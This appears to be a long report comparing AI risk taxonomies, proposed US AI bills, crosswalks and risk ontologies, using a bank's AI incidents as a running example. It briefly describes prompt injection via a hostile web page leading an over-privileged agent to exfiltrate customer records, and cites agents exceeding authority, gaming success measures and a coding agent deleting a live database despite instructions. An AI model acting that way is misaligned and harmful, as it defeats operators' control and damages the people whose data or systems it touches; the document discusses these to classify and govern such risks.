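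The original FRONTIER Act was a bipartisan bill from July 2026. It combined assessments of catastrophic risk with audits and incident reporting, and placed heavier duties on larger developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

The categories of danger in these proposals are much broader than the Repository's 24 risks, and broader still than the techniques in ATLAS. That may not matter much at this stage, because a detailed list doesn't give a regulator the power to inspect models, and a regulator that has that power could borrow a list from MITRE or NIST later.

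Some broad categories still work better than others. The SAFE AI Act would require tests before a company uses a model internally, as well as before it releases one, so developers would find it harder to argue that the law doesn't cover a model still in the laboratory. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The Hugging Face break-in would fit that description fairly well, without anyone first having to decide whether it was prompt injection, loss of control or a failed experiment.

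The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how quickly a developer's models gain new abilities, and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. They call the Act the strongest of the three proposals but criticise its timing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

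None of the three is law. Only the SAFE AI Act has a current Republican backer, and it has just one. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven other AI bills had passed committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Congress evidently has enough draft rules and categories to vote on.

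## Which proposals put everything into one hierarchy?

Some researchers and companies have tried to close the gap by putting official and technical categories into a single hierarchy. Ideally, the bank's compliance officer could start with a broad risk mentioned in a law and work down to something an engineer can test, while the engineer could start with an instruction hidden in a web page and work up to the duty it affects. The AI Risk Repository is nearly broad enough, but it excludes documents about how to assess risk, so it is of little use to the compliance officer.

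A single hierarchy that could serve as both a government risk framework and an academic threat taxonomy would need to draw on sources of both kinds, have enough levels to reach threats specific enough to test, and include some record of legal duties. It would also need to have been evaluated in a way it could have failed, and someone would have to keep it up to date. AIR 2024, Huwyler's taxonomy, Cisco's framework and the Eticas taxonomy each meet some of these conditions. Two smaller schemes cover politics and national security.

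### AIR 2024

Zeng, Klyman and colleagues (2024) built the hierarchy in *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* from eight government policies and 16 company policies. The government policies were the EU's AI Act and data protection law, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and five Chinese regulations and standards. The company policies came from nine developers, including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and mostly list what people may not do with a model. The team read every line, chose one name for each risk that the documents worded differently, and grouped the risks from the bottom up. They avoided using language models for this because a model might have invented entries.

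The hierarchy has four levels, with 4, 16, 45 and 314 categories. One branch, from top to bottom, is:

1. Societal risks
2. Economic harm
3. Disempowering workers
4. Encouraging undue surveillance of workers

The bank's use of AI might fall into the lowest-level category if it tracked every pause its call-centre staff took. The branch has three other lowest-level categories, on workers' rights, job quality and disruption to the labour force. All four come from one sentence in Biden's order, and Zeng and colleagues found none of them in any company policy or any other government's rules.

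The claim about other governments seems to conflict with the AI Act, which treats software for monitoring workers as high-risk. The team probably looked for risks that a document names, whereas the Act names a use. A compliance officer in Frankfurt who relied on this branch would miss the main AI rules that apply to her. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so the branch's only source is no longer in force.

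Even where the sources are sound, the hierarchy lists risks but not the duties attached to them. The bank can't use it to find out who must prevent undue surveillance or what the penalty is. Zeng and colleagues found 23 of the 45 third-level categories in EU law, but that count includes recitals, the introductory passages that explain a law without binding anyone. Only seven categories came with mandatory requirements under the AI Act.

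The total of 314 also makes the list look more detailed than it is. The team produced 60 discrimination categories by combining 20 protected characteristics, such as race and age, with each type of discriminatory activity, and 72 privacy categories by combining types of data with types of violation. Together, these combinations make up 42% of the list. Each describes something that could happen, but adding one more protected characteristic would create several new "risks" without identifying a new danger.

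The security categories mainly cover people who use a model to attack something else, with less attention to attacks on AI systems themselves. They fit a criminal who asks a chatbot for malicious code better than a fraudster who tricks a bank's chatbot, so an engineer would still need ATLAS for the second case.

### Company rules against government rules

AIR 2024 puts company and government rules in one list, which let Zeng and colleagues compare them. The companies named more kinds of risk. DeepSeek, Anthropic, OpenAI and Stability AI each covered more than 70% of the 45 third-level categories, while the EU and China each covered 23, or about half. For the US order, the paper gives 20 categories in one place and 16 in another. It also gives seven as the number of categories common to all three governments but lists ten, including privacy violations, discrimination and automated decision-making.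 These inconsistencies don't change the overall pattern, but anyone citing the exact overlap would need to recount it.

The comparison probably makes companies look more thorough than they are. Zeng and colleagues left out Microsoft, Amazon, Alibaba and 01.AI because their policies were too general to add any categories. That was reasonable for building a list, but the remaining companies have more thorough written policies than average. A company can also ban harassment in one line of its terms of use, while a government has to define it and pay for enforcement.

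Harassment is also AIR 2024's best evidence that detail matters. Every company policy mentioned harassment, but no company named more than six of the 11 forms in AIR 2024, which include threats, trolling and publishing someone's private details.

A list built from rules also reflects the politics of the people who wrote the rules. AIR 2024 includes "subverting state power" and "damaging state interests", which come from Chinese sources, and Zeng and colleagues themselves say that enforcing some of these categories amounts to censorship. Without such entries, though, the list would not accurately record what the three governments regulate.

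### AIR 2024 as a test of models

*AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) later turned the categories into a benchmark, with test prompts based on the 314 risks, after finding that 21 of the 45 third-level categories were covered by at most one earlier benchmark. Stanford hosted a public leaderboard, with releases from June 2024 to February 2025. In July 2026, *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) added new prompts and results for 14 models in four languages.

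A model scores 1 if it refuses a risky request, 0.5 if it is evasive or helps only partly, and 0 if it complies fully. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 1.00, and the other 12 models ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. In English, scores were an average of 0.06 points lower on the new prompts than on the old ones, and DeepSeek V3.2's score was 0.20 lower. The top two models scored 1.00 on both versions, so neither benchmark can be used to distinguish between the safest models any more.

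Nearly all the models scored above 0.75 on non-consensual nudity, but many scored below 0.10 on advice in heavily regulated industries. A low score on such advice isn't necessarily bad. The category comes partly from company rules such as OpenAI's, which barred tailored legal, medical or financial advice unless a qualified professional reviewed it. A benchmark that sends prompts straight to a model can't account for that review. If a human adviser checks everything a bank's chatbot drafts about loans, the bank may be better off with a model that helps than with one that refuses.

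*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) criticizes the original benchmark more broadly. The paper acknowledges that the benchmark is firmly based on real regulations, but objects that it tests a model alone, one message at a time, and doesn't translate scores into risk in actual use. Such a test would miss the theft of the bank's records, which depended on a hostile web page and an agent with too much access.

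Others have used Zeng and colleagues' list for other purposes. *Aligning AI-Driven Cyber Threat with Policy Responses* (Heo, Kang and Choi, 2025), for example, proposed linking it to NIST's documents. Zeng and colleagues said they would update the list as policies changed, but in July 2026 Galdon Clavell and colleagues were still using the 2024 edition, with its 314 categories. Anyone tracing a category to a current law will therefore need to check the law itself.

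### Huwyler's threats and losses

In November 2025, Huwyler proposed a taxonomy for people who have to put a price on AI risk. It has only two levels, with 53 listed sub-threats (the method section gives 52) grouped into nine domains: misuse, poisoning, privacy, adversarial inputs, biases, unreliable outputs, drift, supply chain and theft of intellectual property. Huwyler took the sub-threats mainly from research and technical reports, and also reviewed regulations and standards.

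Each domain leads to one or more of five types of loss: confidentiality, integrity, availability, legal and reputation. A privacy leak, for instance, mainly causes confidentiality and legal losses, such as a fine for the latter. An organisation estimates how often each threat will occur and what it will cost, and uses simulation to decide how much money to hold in reserve.

Suppose the bank expects one successful prompt injection every five years, each costing $500,000. The average loss is $100,000 a year, but a reserve of that size would not cover even one incident. If incidents happen independently at a constant rate, about 82% of years will have none, 16% will have one and 2% will have more. To cover its losses in 95% of years, the bank needs a reserve of $500,000. Simulation extends the same reasoning to many threats with uncertain costs.

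This is an advantage over ATLAS, whose entries cover only the attack. But the taxonomy supplies just the names for the calculation. The bank still has to find the "once in five years" and the "$500,000" elsewhere, which are the difficult parts.

Huwyler's links to official documents are less detailed than the links to losses. Huwyler connects some domains to numbered items in NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, and refers to three articles of the AI Act. Because the links apply to whole domains, prompt injection and employees' unapproved use of AI map to the same two NIST items. Some links are also questionable. Huwyler connects privacy to Measure 2.7, NIST's item on security and resilience, although NIST has a separate item on privacy, Measure 2.10. A compliance officer could use these references as a starting point but would need to check each one.

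### What 133 incidents can prove

Huwyler tested the taxonomy on 133 incidents that the AI Incident Database recorded between 30 May and 17 November 2025. He placed 81 under misuse, 36 under unreliable outputs, 7 under supply chain and the remaining 9 under other categories. Every incident fitted a category, which he presents as empirical validation.

Complete coverage proves little when the categories are broad. A list with only two categories, intentional and unintentional, would also cover all 133 incidents, but it would be useless to the bank. La Malfa and colleagues' workplace study had the same problem. In Huwyler's test, 88% of the incidents fell into two of the nine domains, so the other seven were barely tested.

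The test wasn't fully independent either, since he had already used the same database to help rank the sub-threats by how common they are.

A more informative test would be to have two people classify the incidents separately, down to the 53 sub-threats, and count how often they agree. They would probably disagree fairly often. "Tainted open-source models" belongs to poisoning and "compromised pre-trained model" belongs to supply chain, so a tampered free model could go under either. Copying a model through repeated queries could go under adversarial inputs, which includes "extraction attacks", or intellectual property, which includes "model extraction". These choices matter because each domain leads to its own types of loss and official references.

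Huwyler's paper also contradicts itself about which failures were the most common. According to the method section, unreliable outputs and biases were the most common in incidents from 2019 to 2025. According to the results section, misuse was by far the most common, in incidents from less than six months of 2025, and few biases were counted, probably because companies don't disclose such failures. The method section may describe an earlier version of the analysis. A bank that relied on the method section would spend its money on checking its chatbot for wrong answers and unfair treatment of customers, while one that relied on the results would spend more on stopping fraudsters.

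Neither version measures how often failures actually happen, a limitation shared by all counts from incident databases. Huwyler has published the taxonomy and its supporting files under an open licence, so others can correct them, but he appears to be responsible for maintaining them.

### Cisco's framework

Cisco's framework goes deepest into attacks. In the first version, from December 2025, Chang and colleagues listed 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. For example, the objective "goal hijacking" includes the technique "indirect prompt injection", which includes the subtechnique "obfuscation", in which the attacker disguises the planted instruction. A fourth level is meant for exact procedures, such as a particular way of encoding the text, but Chang and colleagues decided not to catalogue them because there are too many and they change too quickly.

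The bank's engineer would find the theft of customer records more easily here than in AIR 2024 or Huwyler's list, because this list has entries for both parts of the attack, indirect prompt injection and "data exfiltration via agent tooling". Separate lists add 22 threats to the supply chain and 14 to the protocol that connects models to outside tools, with severity ratings and advice on defence.

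Cisco also included harmful content, which fits the structure poorly. Of the 112 subtechniques, 25 are types of content, such as hate speech, profanity and unauthorised financial advice. One is "hallucinations / misinformation", so the chatbot's invented fee waiver falls under an attacker's objective even though there was no attacker. An engineer can work with this, but anyone who cites 112 as the number of attack methods overstates it by more than a quarter.

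Chang and colleagues discuss the law in prose instead of building it into the hierarchy. They suggest, for example, that goal hijacking resembles the illegal access and system interference that the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty, requires countries to outlaw. They also point to three articles of the AI Act. For Article 15, on accuracy and cybersecurity, they call objective 5 "System Manipulation", but their full list calls it "Persistence", which covers ways for an attacker to keep access to a system, so a compliance officer who followed the number would look up the wrong objective. Chang and colleagues also hadn't yet matched the objectives to a full set of controls, and they warn users to assess legal compliance for themselves.

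Cisco's main evidence for the quality of its *Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework* is its own flattering comparison with rival frameworks. Cisco sells products that protect AI systems, so it benefits if customers adopt its vocabulary. That commercial interest is also a reason to expect Cisco to keep the list up to date, and so far it has. The online version promises regular updates and links entries to NIST's attack taxonomy, ATLAS and OWASP's lists.

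The second version came out in September 2026. Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* explains that the company merged prompt injection and jailbreaking into one objective because even researchers disagreed about which was which. Trying to separate them had made its labels less consistent and its detection software less reliable. This is good evidence about the limits of fine categories because it comes from people who had to use them every day.

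Cisco also added an objective called "Agentic Autonomy Failures", with three techniques and eight subtechniques. The techniques are exceeding one's authority, drifting from the assigned goal, and gaming the measure of success. Cisco puts the Hugging Face break-in under the first and third. Cisco also includes the case of a coding agent that deleted a company's live database in July 2025 after repeated instructions to change nothing. These failures have no attacker, so "objective" here doesn't mean an attacker's goal. However, the category covers a danger that most attack catalogues miss.

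Objective 2 was "Jailbreak" in the first version, but in the second Cisco gave that number to the new objective, "Agentic Autonomy Failures". If the bank had labelled last winter's incidents with the number alone, its records would now describe attacks by outsiders as failures of its own agents. Cisco gives no new totals for the second version, so the figures of 19, 40 and 112 apply only to the first.

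To make labelling more consistent, Cisco has also written a long definition of each category, with rules for hard cases and examples of what does and doesn't belong. A language model can apply the whole definition to every decision, which no human reviewer could do from memory. These definitions may help more than additional levels would, because they directly address the disagreement that broad labels hide.

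### The Eticas taxonomy

Galdon Clavell and colleagues designed the Eticas taxonomy around auditors' work. Version 3.0.0, from July 2026, has ten broad categories, such as privacy, governance and agentic AI, divided into 21 sub-groups and 70 subcategories. They based it mainly on their own experience auditing more than fifty AI systems in twelve sectors.

The Eticas proposal splits a risk if it needs two different methods of testing, and merges two risks if auditors would always test them together. This clear rule ties the level of detail to the work of testing. AIR 2024 instead adds a category whenever a policy names something new, which is a sensible way to record policies but can leave a tester with hundreds of near-duplicates.

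Galdon Clavell and colleagues also separate a risk from the ways it comes about. "Worse outcomes for protected groups" is a risk, for example, and a website that people with disabilities can't use is one way it can happen. Many lists put the two side by side, along with causes such as unrepresentative data, which leaves the auditor unsure what to measure.

Theirs is the only scheme here that goes from a named risk to a graded result with published thresholds, as their privacy test on GPT-4 shows. The three results scored 1, 4 and 5 for severity, and the worst score gave the model a grade of E, on a scale from A to E. They also marked the problem as "systemic" because two of the three scores were 3 or higher.

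So far, the method has been run from start to finish on parts of only two categories, privacy and bias, using results from an existing benchmark instead of a live client's system. The entry for leaks of sensitive information also lists "cross-customer contamination", in which one customer's data reaches another, but there is no test for it yet. That may be the most important test for a bank. The entry shows that the test is missing, so nobody will assume that an audit covered it.

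They also checked the taxonomy against the twelve risks in NIST's Generative AI Profile. The taxonomy covered seven directly and four partially. It didn't cover intellectual property, because an audit of a system can't settle questions of copyright or patents. This result is more convincing than Huwyler's 133 out of 133 because the test could fail, and in one case did.

To connect their categories to legal duties, Galdon Clavell and colleagues link them to 18 outside documents, grouped as binding rules and auditable standards, voluntary guidance, or academic work. They grade each link by how closely the two ideas match. The agentic AI category has no close match in the AI Act or ISO/IEC 42001, both of which took shape before such systems became common. The law still applies to agents, but an auditor will find little specific help in the official text.

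Eticas maintains its categories well. When it renames or retires a category, the old identifier redirects to the new one, so a report from last year still makes sense. The weakness is that the public can see only 32 of the 70 subcategories and few of the test thresholds, so another auditor could copy the structure but would have to write most of the tests again.

### Politics and national security

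Arda (2024), in *Taxonomy to Regulation*, comes at the problem from political science. He identifies 12 risks to political systems, in four groups:

- geopolitical pressures, such as an AI arms race
- malicious use, such as disinformation
- environmental, social and ethical risks, such as lost jobs
- violations of privacy and trust, such as censorship

He then assesses the EU AI Act separately, using a draft from just before its adoption, and connects it to his 12 risks at a few points. The Act requires disclosure that deepfakes are artificial, but it doesn't cover autonomous weapons because it excludes military systems. Arda also criticises the exceptions for open-source models and the computing threshold, which covers only the most advanced models. This is useful for a legislator who wants to know what the law leaves out. But he doesn't link each risk to an article, and none of the risks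 is specific enough for an engineer to test.

The *National Security AI Threat Framework* is an unofficial proposal that an individual wrote and posted on a European Commission discussion platform. It describes hostile operations that use AI, including cyberattacks and election interference. Users record who is behind an operation, then score it from 1 to 5 on factors such as how hard it is to detect and how badly it affects civilians. The author tried the framework on 23 of the 29 scenarios in a collection from NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia. This shows that one person could apply it to a range of cases, but not that two analysts would give the same scores. The framework leaves out legal duties, though it might help a national risk planner think about consequences that ATLAS does not cover.

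### Which part of the gap each one closes

| Scheme | Sources | Levels | Legal duties and specific threats | Test | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR 2024 | 8 government and 16 company policies | 4, 16, 45 and 314 categories | Risks from laws, without the duties; few attacks on AI | Used as a benchmark for models | Researchers; 2024 edition still in use |
| Huwyler | Research, technical reports and standards | 9 domains, 53 sub-threats | Threats, with loose links to clauses | 133 incidents, all classified | One academic; open files |
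| Cisco, first version | Security research and existing frameworks | 19, 40 and 112 entries | Detailed attacks; law only in prose | Own comparison with rivals | Vendor; updated after nine months |
| Eticas | Audits of more than fifty systems | 10, 21 and 70 categories | Testable risks, with graded links to laws | Benchmark results in two categories; check against NIST's twelve risks | Audit firm; under half public |
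| Arda | Research and the draft AI Act | 4 groups, 12 risks | Broad risks; separate review of the law | None | One author |
| *National Security AI Threat Framework* | Intelligence and impact-assessment models | Groups of scored categories | Hostile operations; no duties | 23 scenarios | One author; open to changes |

AIR 2024 does the most to connect regulatory language with model testing, and Huwyler links threats to their financial impact. Cisco puts attacks, harmful content and agent failures in one vocabulary, which mainly helps engineers. Eticas covers how to get from a named risk to a result an auditor can defend. Arda helps legislators look for omissions, and the national security framework helps analysts describe the effects of an attack on civilians.

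If the bank could adopt only one proposal, Cisco's would best help it describe the theft, and Eticas's would probably best help it show an auditor that it had looked for the weakness. With either, it would still need a lawyer to find out whom to notify and how quickly.

More levels wouldn't solve that problem, because each entry in a hierarchy is a kind of whatever sits above it. A disguised instruction is a kind of indirect prompt injection, which is a kind of attack. The duty to report a data breach isn't a kind of attack, and it depends on facts that no list of attacks contains, such as whose data the bank lost and where those people live. Galdon Clavell and colleagues had the same difficulty when they linked worse outcomes for protected groups to eight outside documents. They marked none of their ten links as an exact match, partly because a harm is a different kind of thing from an activity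 such as carrying out an impact assessment.

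## Can separate lists be linked without merging them?

A table can link an attack to a duty to report a data breach, even though the duty can't sit beneath the attack in a hierarchy. A crosswalk is a table that does this for whole documents. Each row pairs an entry in one document with an entry in another, and neither document has to change. With a good crosswalk, the bank's engineer could start from the ATLAS entry for data theft and find the rule on reporting breaches.

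Crosswalks are already common. NIST (2025) publishes one between its Generative AI Profile and AI Verify, a testing framework from the Singapore government. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page lists others that users of its AI framework have submitted. NIST requires these to reflect its own framework accurately, but it doesn't endorse the documents they link to. It also warns that neither document necessarily covers everything in the other.

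### How people make a link

Health-RI, a Dutch health-data organisation, has a written procedure for linking entries from separate lists. A "mapper" reads both entries in context, including their definitions and their relations to neighbouring entries. The mapper judges how well they fit, chooses a type of link and explains any choice that isn't obvious. An independent reviewer then checks the link, and the mapper revises it until it passes.

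The type of link matters as much as the pairing. There are four basic types:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Same | "Confabulation" in NIST's Profile and "factual hallucination" in Huwyler's taxonomy |
| Broader | From membership inference in ATLAS to privacy in NIST's framework |
| Narrower | From privacy in NIST's framework to membership inference in ATLAS |
| Related | From data theft in ATLAS to the legal duty to report a breach |

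A control that fully deals with one entry should also deal with an equivalent entry. It may deal with only part of a broader entry, and it may do nothing for one that is merely related.

Many crosswalks omit the type of link. In NIST's table for ISO/IEC 42001, the row for Govern 1.6, on keeping an inventory of AI systems, lists five ISO items about documenting data, tools, computing power and staff. The row for Govern 1.7, on retiring AI systems safely, lists one item, on operation and monitoring. Neither row gives a type of link. The second link looks like "related" at best, because a bank could monitor its chatbot perfectly and still have no plan for switching it off. The table also uses the final draft of the ISO standard, so its item numbers may differ from those in the published version.

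Titles can be misleading too. C5, a German standard for cloud services, has a criterion called "Access to cloud customer data" that requires the cloud company to notify a customer within 72 hours when someone accesses the customer's data. The Art of Service's *Cross-Framework Mapping*, a vendor's review of its own data, reports that the vendor's tables had linked this criterion to access-restriction controls from eight frameworks. A company that trusted those links could have shown an auditor its password rules as evidence that it met a notification duty.

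SNOMED International's *General quality assurance principles for maps*, which concern a widely used vocabulary of clinical terms, include safeguards against such mistakes. The people making a map should confirm that they have the right edition of each document, test a representative sample of links, set a standard for agreement between reviewers, and record who made and checked each link, when and how.

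### 300 tables or 25

Linking every framework directly to every other one takes a lot of tables. Each of 25 frameworks has 24 possible partners, and each table serves two frameworks, so the total is:

25 × 24 ÷ 2 = 300

Linking 25 frameworks to one common list takes only 25 tables, one for each framework. Adding a twenty-sixth framework would take one more table, compared with 25 more if every framework were linked directly to every other.

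The drawback is that a reader who wants to get from one framework to another now has to follow two links. If each link is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, both are right this often:

0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

About 19 of every 100 paths between frameworks therefore contain a mistake, compared with 10 of every 100 direct links. Errors in a path's two links may not be independent, but that can't change the result very much. The number would be 10 if the errors always occurred together and 20 if they never did.

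Reviewers could use the time saved to check the links more carefully. If they raised the accuracy of each link to 95%, the two-step path would be right about 90% of the time (0.95² ≈ 0.90), as often as an unchecked direct link. Making 25 good tables seems more realistic than making 300 mediocre ones, so the common list is probably the better option.

A harder problem is that two correct links can combine into a useless one. Suppose the common list has a single entry for privacy, and membership inference and government surveillance both correctly link to it as narrower entries. An engineer who followed both links would go from leaks of training data to rules about police cameras. Two "same" links combine safely, as do two "broader" links, but sharing a broader entry doesn't show that two entries are related to each other. The common list therefore has to be about as detailed as the documents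 it connects, and writing and maintaining it takes much of the work of building a single hierarchy.

Voicu (2026) ran a small test of linking two lists through a third. In *Validating LLM-Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, she had a language model sort 20 controls from the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix by function, such as preventing a loss or supporting a decision. For 11 of the controls, she could also identify functions by following published crosswalks through a third list. The two methods agreed for seven of the 11, or 64%.

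If the direct links were right 90% of the time and the two-step links 81%, both would be right for about eight of the 11, which is close to the seven that agreed. But a sample this small is compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 31% to 89%. The sample also doesn't show which route was wrong in the four disagreements. Voicu attributes them to ambiguity in how the same control is interpreted in different crosswalks.

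Her other results matter because many organisations now use language models to make crosswalks, which would otherwise take people far too long. The model agreed well with a human expert overall and never invented a category. But in eight pairs of similarly worded controls, it could tell the one that assesses a threat from the one that resists a threat only three times. When Voicu reworded a control without changing its meaning, the model changed its answer about a fifth of the time. If one model makes all 25 tables, it may repeat the same mistake in many of them, and a reviewer who checks only the format won't notice.

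### The OWASP crosswalk

The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), released on 1 September, uses the common-list method on a large scale. Its common list is 51 OWASP vulnerabilities, drawn from four lists, which it links to controls in 25 frameworks, including the EU AI Act, ATLAS, and NIST and ISO documents. Somebody still has to consider 51 × 25 = 1,275 pairs of vulnerability and framework, and one vulnerability may need several controls from the same framework.

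OWASP's *GenAI Security Crosswalk*, the guide to an earlier version with 41 vulnerabilities, shows how the bank might use it. A compliance officer selects the frameworks the bank already follows, and the web tool lists the vulnerabilities those frameworks don't cover. The tool marks the result as "self-assessed" unless the bank uploads security test results. This distinction is sensible because having a control on paper doesn't prove that it works.

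Suppose the officer looks up the theft of customer records as a redirected goal, the first entry on OWASP's list for agents. The guide highlights one link from the agent list to each of three familiar frameworks:

- **EU AI Act:** Article 14, on human oversight
- **ISO/IEC 42001:** control A.5.2, on assessing a system's impact
- **NIST's framework:** Govern 1.7, as the basis for a policy on how much an agent may do by itself

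The first link is reasonable but easy to misread. Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, and the bank's customer-service agent isn't one. The officer could treat the article as good advice, but would be wrong to report it as a legal duty.

The ISO link is useful, because an impact assessment before launch might have led someone to ask why one agent needed so much access. The NIST link is puzzling, because Govern 1.7 covers retiring AI systems safely, which has little to do with an agent's everyday freedom to act. The two are related in that a bank needs to be able to shut down an agent that misbehaves, but an officer looking for a rule about autonomy wouldn't find one there.

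Two routes from this entry also lead to different ISO items. OWASP's direct link takes the officer to the control on impact assessment, while Govern 1.7 and NIST's own crosswalk take her to the item on operation and monitoring. The bank should probably do both, but she would have to read all the items herself to discover that.

Links between lists can also go out of date when a new edition changes the numbering. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced the crosswalk together with a new edition of its top ten for language models, while the earlier guide used the 2025 edition. The new edition kept all ten categories but reordered eight of them, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. Excessive agency is now third, where weak points in the supply chain used to be. An officer who looked up the new number three in an old table would find advice about suppliers instead of advice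 about an agent with too much power.

The new top ten also has its own links to nine outside frameworks and taxonomies, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. OWASP's volunteers therefore have to keep two sets of links from the same ten risks consistent.

### Dhiman's layers and domains

Dhiman argues that most crosswalks have a more basic fault, because listing matching clauses encourages people to think that satisfying one document satisfies the others. In his own scheme, he links ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the EU AI Act but tries to keep their differences visible.

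He compares the documents in five "layers": their purpose, what they govern, their concept of risk, the controls they call for, and the evidence they produce. A single principle can be linked across all five. For the bank, protection against discrimination would lead to a fairness policy, then to a method for measuring bias, then to the AI Act's requirements for data, and finally to a recorded bias test. An auditor could start with the test and trace it back to the principle.

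The practical work falls into eight domains, which Dhiman expects to stay the same when deadlines and legal lists change:

| Domain | EU AI Act | NIST framework and Profile | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Provider and deployer duties; Article 17 | Govern | Clauses 4 and 5 |
| Risk and impact assessment | Article 9 | Map and measure | Clause 6.1 |
| Data | Article 10 | Map and measure | Data controls |
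| Transparency and records | Articles 11–13 and 50 | Accountability and transparency | Documentation rules |
| Human oversight | Article 14 | Govern; human-AI configuration | Oversight controls |
| Robustness, accuracy and security | Article 15 | Safety; security; validity | Lifecycle and security controls |
| Monitoring after launch | Articles 72 and 73 | Manage | Clauses 9 and 10 |
| Suppliers and general-purpose models | Supply-chain and model duties | Value chain | Supplier controls |

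These links are broad. "Map and measure" covers half of NIST's functions and appears in two rows. The NIST column also mixes functions, characteristics of trustworthy AI and risks from the Profile. A manager could use the table to divide up the work, but an engineer would need a much more detailed one.

Dhiman uses a bank's credit-scoring software as an example. The bank first registers the software and records that it is high-risk under the AI Act. It then chooses one set of controls, taking the policies from ISO/IEC 42001, the method for assessing risk from NIST and the binding duties from the Act. Next it prepares one collection of evidence for all three: model documentation, bias and performance tests, decision logs, and an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights. After launch, the bank watches for a decline in accuracy and reviews the controls regularly.

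The bank can use the same evidence for all three documents, but Dhiman argues that it can't apply a conclusion about one to another, because the documents differ in ways that no table can remove. The first difference is legal status. Dhiman says that treating an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as proof of compliance with the Act is a "category error with liability consequences."

The documents also differ in scope. The Act applies to particular systems and the companies responsible for them, NIST's framework covers the work of managing risk, and the ISO standard covers the whole organisation. A bank might have an excellent company-wide data policy and still train a particular model on poor data.

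Finally, the Act assigns risk from a list of uses, while NIST expects the bank to assess it in context. Suppose the bank's tests find that its credit software makes few errors and treats all groups fairly. A NIST-style assessment might then rate the remaining risk as modest, but the Act would still classify the software as high-risk. The Act imposes few requirements on the customer-service agent, yet the agent could leak thousands of records. Averaging the legal and measured ratings would mislead the bank about both systems, so Dhiman records each rating separately.

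This is a strong argument against any crosswalk that treats linked entries as interchangeable. It is weaker against one that labels its links, since "related" doesn't mean "equivalent". Dhiman's own scheme is, in effect, a crosswalk with extra columns for the differences. Even those columns are hard to fill in consistently. For example, he describes the NIST framework as governing the risk-management function in one table and the AI system in its context in another.

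Lawmakers can also give standards legal effect, which narrows a gap that a table can't. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a company that follows an officially adopted "harmonised standard" is presumed to comply with the part of the law that the standard covers. According to Golpayegani and colleagues, European standards bodies had not published the full set of standards as of July 2026, although the deadline had passed.

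The savings Dhiman promises are plausible, but he acknowledges that he has not tested the scheme in the field. He proposes applying it to a portfolio of real systems and measuring how many duplicate controls it removes and how many gaps it finds, compared with separate programmes.

### Links that software can follow

A person usually has to follow the links in a spreadsheet, but software can follow them if someone writes the entries and relations in a formal language, as an ontology. In a 2026 paper, Golpayegani and colleagues described two ontologies they built that work together, the AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) and the Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR).

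AIRO provides 56 kinds of thing and 61 relations between them. The bank could use it to describe its credit software in a chain of short statements:

1. The software has the purpose of judging creditworthiness.
2. It affects loan applicants.
3. It has a risk of refusing some of them unfairly.
4. That risk comes from unrepresentative data.
5. Bias testing is a control for that risk.

VAIR provides a standard vocabulary of 402 terms for such statements, including 118 purposes and 44 sources of risk. If every supplier used the same terms, the bank could combine their descriptions without translating them first.

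The clearest advantage over a spreadsheet is in classifying systems. Golpayegani and colleagues reduce the AI Act's list of high-risk uses to combinations of five facts: the sector, the purpose, what the system can do, who uses it and whom it affects. Software can check every system's description against these rules and flag the systems that are probably high-risk. If lawmakers changed the list, the bank could update the rules and run the check again. Separate queries use the same descriptions to produce the technical documentation the Act requires.

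AIRO also handles one of the differences Dhiman identifies. ISO defines risk by its effect on an organisation's objectives, whereas the AI Act is concerned with harm to people. AIRO uses "consequence" for the direct effect on objectives and "impact" for the effect on individuals, groups, society and the environment. The same record can therefore list a leak's cost to the bank and its harm to customers separately.

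Golpayegani and colleagues tried the ontologies on three cases. One was an imaginary system for supervising online exams. Another was Uber's facial recognition check. Drivers could lose their contracts after two failed matches in a row, and the system's mistakes particularly affected ethnic minorities. The third was VioGén, a Spanish police system that estimates whether a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. Officers could raise its score but mostly trusted it, despite warning signs.

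These examples show that AIRO can describe quite different systems. But the researchers chose all three because they were likely to be high-risk, so the examples can't show whether the rules would correctly clear a harmless system. VAIR is also much more detailed about uses than about harms; it lists only four consequences and five impacts. The work focuses on AI systems because the Act manages the risks of general-purpose models differently.

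IBM's AI Risk Atlas, which sorts risks by where they arise, is more useful for finding the names other lists give to the same risk. IBM used AIRO in a companion tool, now called AI Atlas Nexus, which stores several lists as a network. An engineer can start from one list's entry for membership inference and follow links to the corresponding entries in other lists.

To add a list, a user prepares a file that describes the whole set of links and then gives each link individually. The software can suggest some of the links, but IBM's *Preparing taxonomy mappings* labels this feature experimental and strongly recommends careful review. Careful review matters because once a new list joins a network, software can reach all the others through it, so one bad link can cause errors along many paths.

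MIT's AI Risk Navigator is better suited to officials. The MIT AI Risk Repository website describes it as a way to move between four datasets covering risks, incidents, laws and policies, and experts' priorities. A planner interested in AI-assisted fraud could compare recorded incidents with the laws that address it and experts' views of its severity. If the datasets were unconnected spreadsheets, she would have to match the categories herself.

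The Navigator is only as detailed as the Repository's categories, so the bank's engineer couldn't use it to choose a test. A language model classified the laws, so its errors also appear in the Navigator's links to them.

### Who keeps the links current

| Resource | A question it can answer | Who maintains it |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP crosswalk | Which vulnerabilities do the bank's existing frameworks leave uncovered? | Volunteers, under a named project leader |
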